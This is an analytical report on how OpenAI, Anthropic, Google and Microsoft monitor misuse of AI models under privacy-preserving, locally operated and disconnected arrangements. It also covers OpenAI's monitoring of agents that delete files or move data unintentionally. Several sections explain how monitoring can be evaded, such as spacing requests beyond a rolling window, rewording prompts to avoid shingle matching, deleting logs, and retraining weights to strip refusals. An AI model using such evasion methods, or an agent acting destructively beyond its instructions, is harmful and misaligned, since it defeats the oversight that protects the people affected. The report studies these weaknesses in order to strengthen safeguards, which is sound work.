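OpenAI's existing service for customer-managed keys shows one way to do this. OpenAI's systems create a data key and encrypt a file with it. The customer's key service then encrypts the data key with a master key, which OpenAI says always stays outside its systems. To read the file, OpenAI sends the encrypted data key to the customer's key service, which decrypts and returns it so that OpenAI's systems can decrypt the file.

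The customer can stop this at any time by withdrawing permission. Until then, OpenAI's machines can always obtain readable text, because OpenAI requires the customer to grant permission both to encrypt and to decrypt. OpenAI has not said whether PSP uses the same scheme. If it does, the promise that staff cannot read the text depends on OpenAI's internal controls as well as on the encryption.

### Private Retention

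By late November, OpenAI's documentation described two versions of PSP. In the first, ZDR with PSP, the customer must set up its own storage. In the second, Private Retention (previously called "Eyes Off"), OpenAI keeps encrypted abuse-monitoring logs on infrastructure it manages.

As with Safety Retention, OpenAI can impose Private Retention on a customer that already has ZDR or modified abuse monitoring (MAM), after giving written notice. Unlike Safety Retention, Private Retention does not require a reason connected with severe risk, so OpenAI could impose it on a bank that wants a particular model, even if the bank has done nothing wrong.

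OpenAI excludes these logs from human review "unless required by applicable law". This exception suggests that OpenAI may be able to decrypt the logs itself, since it would otherwise need the customer's help to comply. OpenAI does not mention customer keys in its description of Private Retention, and its general terms for customer-managed keys cover saved application data but not abuse-monitoring logs. A foreign ministry worried about American legal demands should assume that OpenAI can read the logs unless its contract rules this out.

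Private Retention may not preserve everything, either. OpenAI may keep flagged content and a sample of requests from the Decisions API, which it says follows the same policy as the Responses API. If OpenAI kept 5% of unflagged requests, it would have the four flagged requests from the earlier abusive campaign of 200 and about ten others. The extra requests would add context, but a decisive one could easily be missing.

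The arrangement covers only OpenAI's Responses, Chat Completions and Decisions API services. Hospitals with OpenAI's healthcare agreement can send patient information through eligible services under Private Retention, even though OpenAI keeps some of it.

### What OpenAI had running by December 2026

OpenAI planned to begin the rollout and publish a technical white paper in September. In its November documentation, it refers customers to Appendix A of that paper for details of Private Retention, and to a separate guide for setting up PSP with their own storage. Neither document appears to be publicly available. OpenAI's public documentation omits basic details such as how long the customer must keep text and where the monitoring software runs.

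OpenAI's *Changelog*, which records new API features and even small price changes, has no entry for PSP between late May and 5 November. The documentation describes both versions as available to approved customers, so some may already be using them. Private Retention is probably the more established of the two, given its earlier name and its inclusion among the accepted controls for the European region. Public sources do not show how many customers use either.

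OpenAI was certainly running a different alert system, called misalignment monitoring, which it introduced on 3 September with its GPT-6 Astra model. It checks whether an AI agent has misunderstood its instructions, for example by deleting files or sending data somewhere the user did not intend. It does not look for users who break the rules, but it shows how an alert without the underlying text works in practice.

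When the system finds a possible problem, it sends the customer's software an identification number. The software uses the number to fetch a short record containing the model's name, the request number and one of four categories:

- potentially unintended data transfer
- potentially unintended data access
- potentially unintended destructive activity
- other.

OpenAI also includes a field for the reason but leaves it blank for ZDR requests. Even for other customers, the field contains only a description of the category. The customer has to find the request in its own records to learn what happened. A hospital that had kept no records would know that an agent might have deleted something, but not what the agent had been working on.

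OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* warns that the checks can miss problems or flag legitimate work. The checks run separately from the agent, so a harmful action may be complete before the alert arrives. The system checks requests sent through the Responses API but not through Chat Completions. OpenAI also says the alerts are not a complete audit history.

### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

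Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) lets a customer store the monitored text in its own cloud account, encrypt it with its own keys, and choose fully automated review. Customers can adopt these three controls separately, so a company that says it uses EFS may have chosen only some of them.

Anthropic's software searches a "rolling window" of recent traffic for signs of serious misuse, including stolen credentials and attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. It sends its findings to the customer, whose staff investigate. With fully automated review, no Anthropic employee needs to read the text.

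The shorter the window, the easier it is for an attacker to avoid detection by spacing requests out. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that Anthropic has not disclosed the window's length, so customers can't tell what an attacker could hide this way. In the earlier example, a campaign of 200 requests had a 57% chance of collecting at least four flags. If the attacker spreads those requests over 100 days, at two a day, a given 30-day window contains 60 requests and has about a 3% chance of reaching four flags. For a seven-day window, the chance is about 0.02%.

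Anthropic says only that EFS flags "go directly to the customer and their people take it from there". It does not say whether it also receives any part of an alert, such as a count or a category. OpenAI states that it receives the category and severity.

On its own platform, Anthropic would still have the results of its real-time classifiers, so it could ban an account that repeatedly asked for help with a known weapon. But it might not learn the result of comparing many harmless-looking requests.

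Some human access may still be possible. Scott DePasquale, who runs the group of bank security chiefs that advised Anthropic, said its members had helped define when "a human is ever permitted to look". Anthropic has not published those conditions.

Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but a customer that stores the text pays its cloud provider for storing and moving the data, and pays staff to handle the alerts. A large bank probably has security staff on duty at night, but a small clinic may have one IT contractor, who would not see a Saturday alert until Monday.

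Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* (EFS) describes a phased rollout to eligible customers, with broad availability planned for autumn 2026. Until customers with temporary zero data retention receive EFS, they use Fable without the original 30-day log or the monitoring that will replace it.

### Google's logs and "anonymized shingles"

Google uses a related system for one of its own models, Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive). Google may log prompts and answers for up to 30 days "inside the customer's environment", at no charge to the customer. Customer-managed keys do not cover these logs, so a customer can't block the monitoring by withdrawing a key, which might be possible under the OpenAI and Anthropic designs.

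Google staff may read flagged prompts only if the customer is on Google's standard online terms, as with ordinary Gemini models. Google therefore says the logs meet zero data retention (ZDR) standards for customers with a master agreement.

Google says its automated processing creates "anonymized shingles" and analyses patterns of use. It does not define the term. In computer science, a shingle is usually a short run of consecutive words, and programs use shingles to find texts that are nearly the same. The sentence "how do I reset the office router" contains five three-word shingles:

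- how do I
- do I reset
- I reset the
- reset the office
- the office router

If another user writes "printer" instead of "router", only the last shingle changes. Four of the six different shingles appear in both sentences, a similarity of 67%. A program can replace each shingle with a hash, a number calculated from its words, and compare the numbers without storing the sentences.

If Google's system works this way, it could find hundreds of small variations on one forbidden prompt, or the same script sent from many accounts. It would be much worse at recognising the same idea in different words. For example, "Steps for restarting our work router" shares no shingle with the original sentence. An attacker could use another AI model to reword each prompt, and a campaign whose steps all differ might never produce a match.

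Hashing also gives only limited anonymity. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows a trillion possible three-word shingles, and a modern graphics card can calculate a trillion simple hashes in minutes. Anyone who held the hashes and knew the method could work out many of the original phrases. Mixing a secret number into the calculation would stop only people who didn't know the number. Google doesn't explain how it anonymises the shingles, how long it keeps them or whether they leave the customer's environment.

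### Confidential computing and attestation

Customers cannot easily check a promise that only software will read the text. Gogia considers verification the main difficulty with OpenAI's system, since the security industry has already worked with indirect signals for a generation. Special hardware could partly solve this problem.

Confidential computing uses chips that can run a program in a sealed area of memory. The chip encrypts that memory, so the people who administer the machine cannot normally read it. Remote attestation lets someone elsewhere check which program is running there. For PSP or EFS, the process could work like this:

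1. The chip loads the monitoring program into the sealed area and calculates a hash of its code. Changing even one character of the code would produce a different hash.
2. The chip signs the hash with a secret key that its manufacturer vouches for.
3. The customer's key service checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the version the customer has approved.
4. If they match, the key service releases the data key to that program.
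5. The program decrypts the logs inside the sealed area and sends out only its alerts.

This would protect the logs much better than a rule against employees opening files. If an engineer altered the program to copy prompts to another server, its hash would change and the customer's key service would not unlock the logs.

But a matching hash shows only that the approved program is running. Someone still has to read the program's code to confirm that it doesn't leak the text. The hash doesn't show whether the program detects misuse well or whether the logs it receives are complete, and it usually doesn't show which country the machine is in. It also covers only the monitoring program, while the model may process the same prompt on an ordinary server.

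The hardware's protections can also fail. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from chips of this kind, sometimes by attaching equipment to the machine. When a developer's program runs in someone else's data centre, the local staff have the physical access needed for that kind of attack.

Software updates are a harder problem, because a developer has to keep changing its monitoring program as attackers adapt, and every change produces a new hash. A bank that inspects each version before approving it may have outdated protection for weeks. If it instead approves any version OpenAI signs, it again has to trust OpenAI.

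Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, lists updates, appeals and incident handling among the unsolved problems. Tetali argues in a conference talk, *Improving Safety with Privacy*, that these technologies can still offer stronger and more auditable guarantees than policy alone. OpenAI and Anthropic did not mention confidential computing when they announced PSP and EFS, so customers should not assume that either system includes it.

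### Stolen credentials

These designs work best against stolen credentials, where the customer is the victim and has a strong reason to act. Suppose a thief steals a French bank's API key and uses it at night to write malware. The monitoring software detects the unusual activity and alerts the bank. The bank's security team can then read the prompts, confirm that no employee wrote them and cancel the key.

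The bank could lose this protection if the thief also had the password of an administrator of its cloud account, because the thief might then be able to delete the logs or redirect the alerts. Sending an alert to the developer as well would provide a useful second warning. OpenAI's design includes this, but Anthropic's may not.

A thief with keys from many companies is harder to catch because the thief can spread one campaign across them, leaving only a fragment in each company's log. The hacktivist who used keys stolen from Anthropic's customers could have done this. OpenAI and Anthropic say they want to detect misuse that spans accounts, but they do not explain whether their software can compare logs that belong to different customers and have different keys. It may compare only the accounts within one organisation.

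OpenAI could look for similar signals from several customers in the same week. This works only if each log contains enough evidence to produce a signal, which was very unlikely when the earlier campaign was split across ten logs. The flag counts from OpenAI's real-time checks might partly make up for missing signals.

### A rogue employee

An employer can often judge its own staff better than a developer can. Suppose a scientist at a drug company asks for help making a toxin more stable. The company can check whether the scientist is working on an approved painkiller, while OpenAI would see only a category and a severity rating. A bank would recognise its own security testers, whose ordinary work may resemble a cyberattack.

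The outcome then depends on who receives the alerts. If the rogue employee runs the security team, they may be able to dismiss the alert. A sensible company would send alerts to two departments, but the developers have not said whether they require customers to do this.

The employer might also dismiss the scientist quietly to avoid embarrassment, unless the law requires it to report the case. The category and severity do not include the scientist's name, so OpenAI could not recognise the same person when they opened a personal account the following week. An investigator who could read the stored text might have found a name, or details that linked the two accounts.

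### When the customer is the abuser

The designs are weakest against an institution that is itself misusing the model. Suppose a company runs a romance scam and has its own cloud storage and encryption keys. The monitoring software would send its alerts to the people running the scam, who could learn which conversations triggered alerts and change their instructions to the model until the alerts stopped.

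The signal gives OpenAI some protection against such a customer. If serious fraud alerts kept arriving, OpenAI could demand an explanation or suspend the account without seeing any prompts. But the customer would choose which records to share when appealing, and could send only harmless ones. OpenAI could also impose Safety Retention and let its staff read newly flagged content, but it has to warn the customer first.

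With EFS, Anthropic might not know that the software had found anything, but it could still act on its real-time classifiers, account records or a tip from outside. Tips would be harder to follow up. When All Eyes on Wagner told Anthropic about a pro-Russian radio operation, Anthropic could examine what the account had done. If the suspect were an EFS customer with all three controls, the text would be in the suspect's own storage.

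Anthropic argues that customers should do the review because regulated companies already have staff with the training and clearance to read sensitive material. It agrees that a human reviewer helps by confirming misuse and clearing false alarms, but says many customers need that person to be their own employee. OpenAI replies that its limited signals resemble those its existing safety systems use, and that customers can share evidence to support an investigation into verified abuse.

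These are good answers for a bank with a stolen key or a rogue trader. They depend on the customer wanting to stop the misuse, and neither company addresses customers that don't in its announcement. Both companies accept only eligible customers, which may keep out an obvious scam, but a state agency with a respectable name would be harder to screen out.

### Withholding or altering the logs

A customer that controls the storage could try to delete records, withdraw the key or keep the text too briefly. The Stack reports that EFS customers will store the data under their own retention policies. If a customer deleted everything after two days, the software could not find a pattern that took two weeks to develop. Anthropic may set a minimum retention period, but it has not published one.

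If the developer's systems write each record as they answer the request, the customer cannot keep an incriminating prompt from being recorded. If the customer's software writes the records, the customer could leave out anything it liked, although the developer would know how many requests it had answered and could compare that with the number of records.

A developer could also detect later changes to the customer's records without keeping their text. For each new record, its system would calculate a hash from the record and the previous hash, then keep only the latest hash. If the customer later changed one word in record 612, every hash from that record onward would differ when recalculated, including the last. The developer would know that the records had been changed, but could not recover the original word. It might then suspend the service until the customer explained the change. OpenAI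 and Anthropic have not said whether they do this.

The table compares the four arrangements, assuming that EFS customers choose all three controls. It leaves out the exception for suspected child abuse images.

| Arrangement | Where the text rests | Who receives the alert | Developer's staff can read the text | Customer could interfere with the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ZDR with PSP | Storage the customer controls | The customer; OpenAI receives category and severity | Only what the customer shares | Probably, unless the setup requirements prevent it |
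| OpenAI, Private Retention | OpenAI's infrastructure | Probably the same as above | If the law requires it | Only if it controls the key |
| Anthropic, EFS | The customer's cloud account | The customer; Anthropic's share is undisclosed | Not routinely | Probably, unless the setup requirements prevent it |
| Google, Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive) | "Inside the customer's environment" | Not stated | Flagged prompts, but not with a master agreement | Not by withdrawing a key; Google does not address deletion |

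### Where the analysis runs

None of the three companies promises that the monitoring will run in the customer's country. Even if a German hospital kept its logs in Frankfurt and controlled the encryption key, the monitoring software might decrypt the text on a machine in the United States. Readable patient data would then have left Germany.

OpenAI's inference residency covers the computation that produces an answer, but its public terms do not make clear whether this includes later safety analysis. There is a similar question about storage under Private Retention. OpenAI's API residency promise covers only data that a feature needs to save to work, and an abuse-monitoring log does not obviously qualify, even though OpenAI accepts Private Retention for its European region.

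Anthropic warns that EFS customers may have to pay data egress fees, which cloud providers usually charge when data leaves their network or moves to another region. This suggests that some customers' text will leave the place where they store it. Anthropic names only Amazon, Microsoft and Google as examples of storage providers, and a European customer that chooses one of them would still keep its logs with an American company.

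Google promises to keep its other abuse-monitoring logs in the customer's chosen region. It doesn't make that promise for Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive) and refers only to the customer's environment. That environment may well be in the chosen region, but a ministry with a strict residency duty would need Google to confirm this in writing.

A developer could solve the problem by running its monitoring program on confidential computing hardware inside the country. Attestation would then assure the developer that the local operator had not altered the program, and would give the customer the same assurance about the developer. Both sides would need separate evidence of the machine's location.

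### Missing error rates

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not published detection or false-alarm rates for any of these systems, so customers can't compare the systems with the 30-day logs they are meant to replace. A system that catches 90% of the campaigns the logs would help catch might be acceptable in exchange for greater privacy, but one that catches 10% would leave Anthropic's original concern largely unaddressed.

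Customers could measure some of this. A bank that receives its own alerts can count how many were mistakes, and the banks that advised Anthropic could combine their results. To measure what the software misses, they would need to stage campaigns with the developer's permission, spread the requests over days or weeks, and count how many campaigns produced an alert. The test could also show whether the software recognises a single campaign split among several banks.

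## Locally operated and disconnected systems

Even when customers store their own logs, the developer's software can search them and the developer can suspend an account. Some governments want to prevent both. They can put a local company in charge of running the service, install a model on machines with no outside connection, or download a model's weights and run the model themselves.

### OpenAI for Germany

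In September 2025, OpenAI and the German software company SAP announced OpenAI for Germany, a service for government offices and research institutions. SAP's subsidiary Delos Cloud would run the service in Germany on Microsoft's Azure technology, and SAP planned to expand Delos to 4,000 GPUs for AI. OpenAI planned to launch the service in 2026 and expected it to reach millions of public employees, partly through AI agents built into work such as records management (OpenAI, 2025).

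Delos spent much of 2026 getting ready. btw.media, which reviewed evidence on the company up to July, reports that Delos had two working operations centres, near Gütersloh and Leipzig, and that its data centres were in final preparation in January. In May, a state theatre in Stuttgart began a pilot with Office 365 and selected Azure services. european.cloud's *Delos Cloud*, an undated independent overview, lists about 60 Azure services on the platform, not including Azure OpenAI. There seems to be no public announcement that officials have started using OpenAI's models on Delos.

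If the service does launch, OpenAI will probably receive very little data from it. Delos owns the infrastructure and runs the platform with staff from Arvato Systems, a German IT company, while Microsoft supplies the technology. The platform is physically separate from Microsoft's cloud, according to european.cloud. Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, monitors and controls the telemetry (technical data such as error reports) that leaves the platform. Some of that telemetry may reach Microsoft, but OpenAI doesn't receive prompts even from ordinary Azure.

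On ordinary Azure, Microsoft's software scores customers' behaviour and Microsoft's employees review the harder cases. Delos would have to run that software and find its own reviewers, give Microsoft access, or operate without misuse monitoring. OpenAI's announcement does not mention such monitoring.

The Decoder's *SAP and OpenAI plan to launch an AI platform* asks whether American authorities could use the CLOUD Act to get data from a service built on Azure. The service's separation from Microsoft is a reasonable defence, but it may not hold during repairs. european.cloud asks whether Microsoft's engineers will help with faults that Delos's staff cannot fix. If they do, an engineer might see a prompt in a crash report, which would weaken confidentiality but do little to detect misuse.

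### Google's and Microsoft's disconnected systems

Google designed the air-gapped version of Google Distributed Cloud to work without ever connecting to Google or the public internet. Gemini runs on servers in a building the customer chooses. Google, a contractor or the customer can maintain the machines and install updates. At a defence ministry, the people doing this work would usually have security clearance and follow the ministry's rules, whoever employs them.

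The system has no network connection to Google, so it sends Google no prompts, answers or classifier results. Google knows the system's buyer and approximate size. It would learn what a user had done only if someone carried the information out, for example in a diagnostic file about a fault.

Audit logs stay on site too. They typically record who used which service and when, but not the text of prompts, so a ministry that wants to investigate prompts has to make sure the system saves them.

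Google does not publish Gemini's weights, so it has to protect them on machines it may never have access to again. In 2025, Google and the chip maker Nvidia announced that they would use confidential computing to protect both the weights and the customer's prompts. If the protection works, a ministry can use Gemini but can't copy the weights or alter them freely.

BASTA!'s *Microsoft Sovereign Cloud* (2026) compares control and compliance across Microsoft's three kinds of sovereign cloud: public, private, and national partner clouds such as Delos. The private version includes Azure Local, which customers install on their own premises and can run with no connection to Microsoft. Administrators manage accounts and permissions through a local copy of Azure's control system.

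A companion product, Foundry Local, runs the AI models. Microsoft has mainly offered models on it whose weights anyone can download, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. A customer that wants OpenAI's newest closed models would need to check whether Microsoft offers them for offline use.

If something breaks, the customer can export diagnostic logs and decide whether to send them to Microsoft. Otherwise Microsoft receives nothing from the disconnected system, and neither does OpenAI.

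### Models that customers download

An organisation that downloads a model's weights can keep running the model without further contact with the developer. OpenAI, Mistral, the Chinese companies behind Qwen and DeepSeek, and many research groups publish weights. According to *AI made in Germany* (2026), a German research consortium developed Soofi S, which runs on companies' own hardware, to reduce dependence on American providers.

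No data goes to the developer unless the user sends it. An administrator who doubts this can block the server's internet access.

Many organisations use open-weight models through a hosting company instead of running them themselves. The French provider Cloud Temple offers 45 such models, including Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek, on infrastructure with SecNumCloud, a French security certification (Cloud Temple's *FAQ zu dem LLMaaS-Cloud-Temple-Serviceangebot*). If one model refuses a request for malware, the user can try the other 44 through the same service. The models' developers would not see these attempts, so only Cloud Temple could notice the pattern.

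A large cloud company may still act against misuse of downloadable models that it hosts. AWS does not apply its 30-day retention rule to OpenAI's downloadable models, but it reserves the right to run automated abuse detection on any model in Bedrock. If AWS suspects a violation, it may email the customer to ask how they use the service, and it can suspend a customer that doesn't reply.

### The safeguards that remain

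A model that has no link to its developer can still have several protections, though most of them depend on the people running it.

| Protection | Who can switch it off | Would the developer know? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals trained into the model | Anyone who can retrain the weights | No |
| Classifiers shipped with the model | Whoever runs the server | No, unless the system reports its settings |
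| Local logs | The operator or the customer | No |
| Contractual audits | The customer, by refusing or restricting them | It would know about the refusal, but not what the customer was hiding |
| Licence terms | Nobody, but users can ignore them | Only through a tip, a leak or published evidence |
| Power to withhold updates | The developer can waive it; the customer can get round it by keeping the old version | Only that the customer had stopped taking updates |

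Refusals work without a network because they are part of the model. They are difficult to remove from Gemini on sealed hardware but much easier to remove from a downloaded model, because anyone with the weights can retrain it on examples of answering forbidden requests. Researchers have done this repeatedly, and hobbyists publish "uncensored" versions of popular models, so a user may not need to retrain one. When OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in 2025, it acknowledged that it could not revoke access to them later.

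**Classifiers** can run next to the model on the same premises. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, is a downloadable classifier that comes in two sizes. Most classifiers learn fixed categories during training, but this one works from a written policy:

1. The operator writes a policy describing what users may and may not do.
2. The classifier receives the policy together with a prompt or an answer.
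3. It reasons about whether the text breaks the policy and returns a verdict.
4. The operator's own software decides whether to block the text, record it or let it through.

A hospital could allow its toxicologists to discuss lethal doses and change the policy the next day without retraining anything. But because the operator chooses the rules, a scam company could write a policy that allows scams. OpenAI warned that the classifier takes time and computing power to run, and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can be more accurate.

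A ministry with few GPUs might therefore check only some of its traffic. If it checked one request in ten, the abusive campaign in the earlier example would receive 0.4 flags on average instead of four, and would almost never trigger an investigation.

Local logs can record every prompt, but an administrator who misuses the model may be able to delete them. A second department could keep a copy. The chained hashes described earlier could also work without a network. An auditor would note the latest hash on each visit, then check on the next visit that the older records still produce it.

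**Audits** could reveal that a classifier had been off for months if the logs recorded its settings. A customer with enough warning could switch it back on before the auditor arrived, and a military customer might not admit a foreign auditor at all. German authorities audit software updates on Delos, according to european.cloud. That protects the platform from bad updates but doesn't reveal how officials use the model.

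**Licence terms** most influence companies that fear a lawsuit or bad publicity. OpenAI published gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that permits almost any use. Some other developers ban particular uses, but they can't enforce a ban until they find out about a violation.

**Withholding updates** puts more pressure on customers that use a closed model, since they can't build Gemini's successor. The pressure works slowly, and buyers of sovereign systems take steps to resist it. Delos can keep running without updates in a crisis. It also signed an agreement with Microsoft to maintain service if sanctions restrict Microsoft's cloud in Europe, according to SAP's *Delos Cloud Forms Alliances with Bleu and Microsoft* (2025).

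After losing access to Fable 5 in June, buyers have good reason to want a system that can keep working under American sanctions. But such a system can also keep working if its developer cuts off updates to stop misuse, and the cutoff would leave honest users with ageing safeguards.

### How isolated safeguards age

A classifier detects the kinds of misuse that its training examples or written rules cover. When a developer runs its own service, investigators can spot a new trick in the traffic, add examples of it and retrain the classifier. When the model runs on an isolated system, the developer may not find out about a new trick used there, and fixes for tricks found elsewhere arrive late.

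Delos has to wait for the authorities to audit each update, so european.cloud asks how current Delos's software will be. On a disconnected system, someone also has to carry the update in and test it. The developer of a downloaded model can't update existing copies, and users may ignore a newer version because they have already adapted the old one.

As another example with invented figures, suppose a new classifier recognises 90% of the methods that people use to misuse a model. Each month, 8% of the methods in use give way to new ones that it does not recognise. After n months without an update, the share it recognises is 0.9 × 0.92ⁿ:

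| Months since training | Share of methods recognised |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 2 | 76% |
| 6 | 55% |
| 8 | 46% |
| 12 | 33% |

If an update arrives every six months and is two months old when it arrives, the share falls from 76% just after each update to 46% just before the next. A developer that retrains its own classifier every month would keep the share above 82%.

Faster delivery of updates helps only with methods that the developer knows about. If a quarter of new methods appear only on isolated systems and nobody reports them, they would make up about 16% of the methods in use there after a year. Even an update delivered without delay would then raise the share of methods recognised to only about 76%.

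The true rates probably vary a great deal by subject. The chemistry of a well-known poison doesn't change, so an old classifier may remain useful for it, but tricks for getting past a model's safeguards change quickly. A local operator with gpt-oss-safeguard has to discover a new trick first, but can then add it to its written policy the same day without waiting for a developer.

Mistakes can also last longer on isolated systems. If a classifier shipped with a disconnected model had a gap like the one Anthropic missed for eleven months, the developer would have to tell every customer and supply a fix. Each customer would then have to run the repaired classifier on its old logs, if it had kept any.

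### What local security teams monitor

Operators argue that local staff can monitor misuse better because they know the users. An agency's security staff can, for example, ask a manager whether an official was assigned to a case, and they can read secret files that outside reviewers could not open. Arvato Systems, which has a commercial interest in Delos, presents OpenAI for Germany as a package that covers access control, logging and incident handling.

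The earlier calculation somewhat supports this argument. In a ministry with 2,500 users, the four-flag rule would put about 47 innocent people under suspicion. Local staff could clear them all in a day, at ten minutes each.

But if only one account in 10,000 is abusive, three out of four such ministries would have no abusive accounts. Their security teams might go years without a real case, so they would have little chance to learn what misuse looks like or to notice that their classifier had stopped working. A developer that serves a million accounts would have about 100 cases to learn from.

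Public accounts of what local operators monitor mostly cover platform security. Mittelstand Cafe's *BCC ist Delos-Cloud-Partner für sichere Migration und Governance* (2026), a press release from a Delos partner, describes automated controls over data, access and permissions. Such controls could catch an official who opens another department's files, but would not catch one with the proper permissions who asks the model to write malware.

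Delos also has a security operations centre near Frankfurt. Teams in such centres normally look for signs of attacks on the computer system, such as stolen passwords or unusual network traffic. They could monitor for misuse of a model too, but would need readable prompts, a classifier, and authority to investigate the agency's own employees.

*Fragen & Antworten zur Nutzung des Microsoft Azure OpenAI Service*, a draft guide to using the ordinary Azure service at a university, shows how limited a customer's role can be. The university can make its own exceptions to the technical blocks, and people who trigger a block face no automatic penalty. This is reasonable for a researcher blocked by mistake. But unless someone reviewed the blocked attempts, a user could keep rewording a forbidden request until it got through.

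Responsibility can also become unclear when several companies run a service. btw.media notes that one fault on Delos could involve Delos, a service partner, a software supplier and the customer's IT department, so the contract has to specify who calls whom. It would be just as unclear who is responsible for handling a misuse alert.

The work also costs money. Delos has said it would charge 15% more than Microsoft's German list price for Microsoft services, and this surcharge has to help pay for German operations and separate infrastructure. Prompt reviewers would add to these costs.

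Security teams rarely publicise how they catch insiders, so some may do more than these sources suggest. An operator that monitors misuse should be able to tell a buyer who asks how many prompts it flagged in the last quarter, how many of those a person read and how many accounts it suspended.

### Strict terms and the pull of open weights

Strict monitoring can drive customers to models that nobody monitors. A hospital that can't accept Anthropic's 30-day log might download a model instead, and Anthropic would then lose its real-time checks on the hospital's use as well as the log.

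Suppose a developer can detect 60% of misuse under strict terms and 40% under gentler ones. If the strict terms cause a share f of the misuse to move to unmonitored models, the developer detects 0.6 × (1 − f) of the original total. When f exceeds one third, the developer detects less misuse under the strict terms than under the gentler ones.

The calculation depends on how much of the misuse comes from the customers who leave, which may differ from their share of all customers. One criminal group could account for far more misuse than a thousand hospitals. Serious criminals also have reason to avoid even gentler monitoring, so some would leave under either set of terms. Anyone who moves to a weaker model may also be able to do less harm.

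Governments were already running their own models before Anthropic introduced its rule in June 2026. *Digitale Souveränität und grosse Sprachmodelle in der Bundesverwaltung* (Wachsmann, Goldacker and colleagues, 2025) is a study of language models in Germany's federal administration, written for the Kompetenzzentrum Öffentliche IT, a government IT research centre. It found that the models mostly ran on the administration's own hardware and that agencies could operate them without an outside provider.

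Agencies could also replace a model with low to moderate effort, which makes them less dependent on any one developer. But each new model is trained to refuse different requests, so an agency would have to test its safeguards again after every switch.

Governments kept investing in local AI during 2026. In May, Germany's digital ministry awarded T-Systems and the IT company SVA contracts worth up to €249.6 million for a federal AI cloud (Cornelißen, 2026, *KI-Cloud und GovTech*). The cloud will include GPU environments, where agencies could run downloaded models.

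In October, Germany's digital ministry denied reports that it had stopped a project with SAP and Mistral, and said it still relied on European AI, according to heise online's *Digitalministerium stellt klar* (2026). Austria began introducing an assistant called GovGPT in July, starting with the Federal Chancellery. GovGPT processes officials' requests in the government's own computing centre (APA-OTS's *Pröll* (2026)), but local processing alone doesn't show that a model has open weights.

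Sovereignty requirements seem to affect which models customers want. SAP uses Claude as its main reasoning model but offers Mistral and Cohere to customers that want a sovereign option, according to Forrester's *SAP Sapphire 2026* (2026). Mistral and Cohere publish the weights of some models but also sell access to closed ones.

These examples show strong demand for models that governments can control, but none shows that monitoring terms caused it. The German study and Soofi S point to independence from outside suppliers as a motive. Customers who disliked Fable's terms could also keep zero data retention on Anthropic's other models, which was easier than running their own model. If every leading closed model required logging, customers who had promised to keep no text would have far more reason to switch to open weights.

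## When the host government is the customer

OpenAI applies its "red-line principles" to every deployment under OpenAI for Countries. They rule out enabling mass surveillance or persecution. In its February 2026 statement, OpenAI also promises not to let anyone use its models to exclude or manipulate people on a large scale, or to erode participation in civic life.

Governments are better placed than most customers to misuse AI models, because they control the police and can demand phone records. If a government also hosts the model and receives the misuse alerts, it would have to report its own misuse.

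The principles come from the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI trains its models to follow the Spec, so a model may refuse an explicit request to help persecute someone, even on a server that OpenAI can't access. OpenAI does not explain how it would discover a less obvious breach.

### What OpenAI could see

Suppose an interior ministry collects the messages of a trade union's members and uses an OpenAI model to find the people who organise strikes, so that the police can arrest them. The ministry sends each message with a short instruction to translate it, list the people it mentions or judge whether the writer supports a strike. A polling company might send the same instructions. Someone would have to read many of the requests together, or know what the police did next, to recognise the ministry's purpose.

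| Arrangement | What OpenAI would have | What it would lack |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's service with ordinary logging | Up to 30 days of prompts and answers, classifier flags and system data | Older requests, and what the police did with the answers |
| OpenAI's service with zero data retention (ZDR) | Classifier flags and system data | The text |
| ZDR with Private Safety Processing | The category and severity of any alert, and system data | The text, unless the ministry shared it |
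| Locally operated cloud | Probably only its contract with the operator | The text, the flags and the users' identities |
| Disconnected system or downloaded weights | Nothing from the system itself | Everything except what someone leaked |

A foreign ministry that uses the API with local storage will rarely have ordinary logging, because of OpenAI's retention terms for most regions. OpenAI could get some text through Safety Retention, but only after warning the ministry.

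Classifier flags would be weak evidence here, because police officers investigating a real crime also translate messages and list the people in them.

### Microsoft and the Israeli defence ministry

Microsoft has investigated a government customer, Israel's defence ministry, and published some of its findings. The company sells software, cloud storage and AI services such as translation to the ministry. In early 2025, employees and members of the public raised concerns about reports that the Israeli military was using these services to target civilians in Gaza.

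Microsoft's *Statement on the issues relating to technology services in Israel and Gaza* (2025) describes the first review, which the company completed in May. Microsoft and an outside firm interviewed dozens of employees, studied documents, and found no evidence that the ministry had used the technology to harm people or had broken Microsoft's terms. But Microsoft acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on a government cloud supplied by other companies.

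On 6 August 2025 The Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, published a much more specific allegation. It reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure to store phone call recordings it had collected through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. IHRB's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* identifies the unit as Unit 8200, part of military intelligence, and says the arrangement had been secret for years. Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to carry out a second review.

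In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees on 25 September that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report, including evidence that the ministry used Azure storage in the Netherlands and also used AI services. The reviewers had examined Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. Microsoft disabled specific subscriptions, including some for storage and AI.

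The reviewers did not open the ministry's files, because Microsoft promises customers not to do so in this kind of investigation. Smith thanked The Guardian and said its sources had information that Microsoft "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments".

Both reviews relied on Microsoft's internal records, but only the second found a problem, most likely because the journalists had told Microsoft which unit, service and kind of data to look for.

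The suspension probably came too late to affect the recordings. Unit 8200 appears to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, according to Guardian coverage excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer it to Amazon Web Services. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to The Guardian's request for comment.

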